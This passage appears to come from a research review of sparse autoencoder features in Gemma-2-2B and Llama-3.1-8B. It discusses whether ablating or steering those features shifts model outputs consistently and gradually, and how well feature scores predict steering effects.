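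The prediction also requires g to be similar across inputs, which may be uncommon. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. The direction of change was consistent for few features. Features linked to facts, such as the country a city belongs to, had more orderly effects than features linked to operations such as copying. But a graded two-choice task is less demanding, because only the difference between two logits has to change consistently.

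A feature's activity does not reliably indicate which way steering it will shift the model's answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients used to select features with the measured effects of steering. Across four sets of comparisons, the signs disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases, where chance would produce 50%. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, had more success predicting which features would steer consistently and with few side effects, using measures such as how close a feature's direction lies to others. The best predictors differed between models, so such measures can narrow down the candidates but cannot replace testing them by intervention.

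The art feature's curve resembles a sigmoid up to +500, but averaging across prompts could have produced this shape. The log-odds are −2.2 at −500, 0 without steering and 4.3 at +500, which is compatible with equal steps given 72 outputs at each strength. The prompts were three open-ended questions and three practical tasks. If, without steering, every open-ended question produced philosophical words and no practical task did, the average would be exactly 50%. Negative steering could then have switched the words off for the open-ended questions, and positive steering could have switched them on for the practical tasks, without any single prompt responding gradually. Fitting each prompt separately would show whether individual responses were gradual.

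A feature in Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer example of control in both directions. Suppressing it reduced the share of open-ended answers with its characteristic vocabulary from 97% to 40%, while strengthening it raised the share in practical tasks from 0% to between 50% and 80%. The text remained coherent, and its vocabulary was slightly more varied than without steering. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes about, but not that it affects graded sensitivity, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not ablate the feature and their prompts had no evidence levels.
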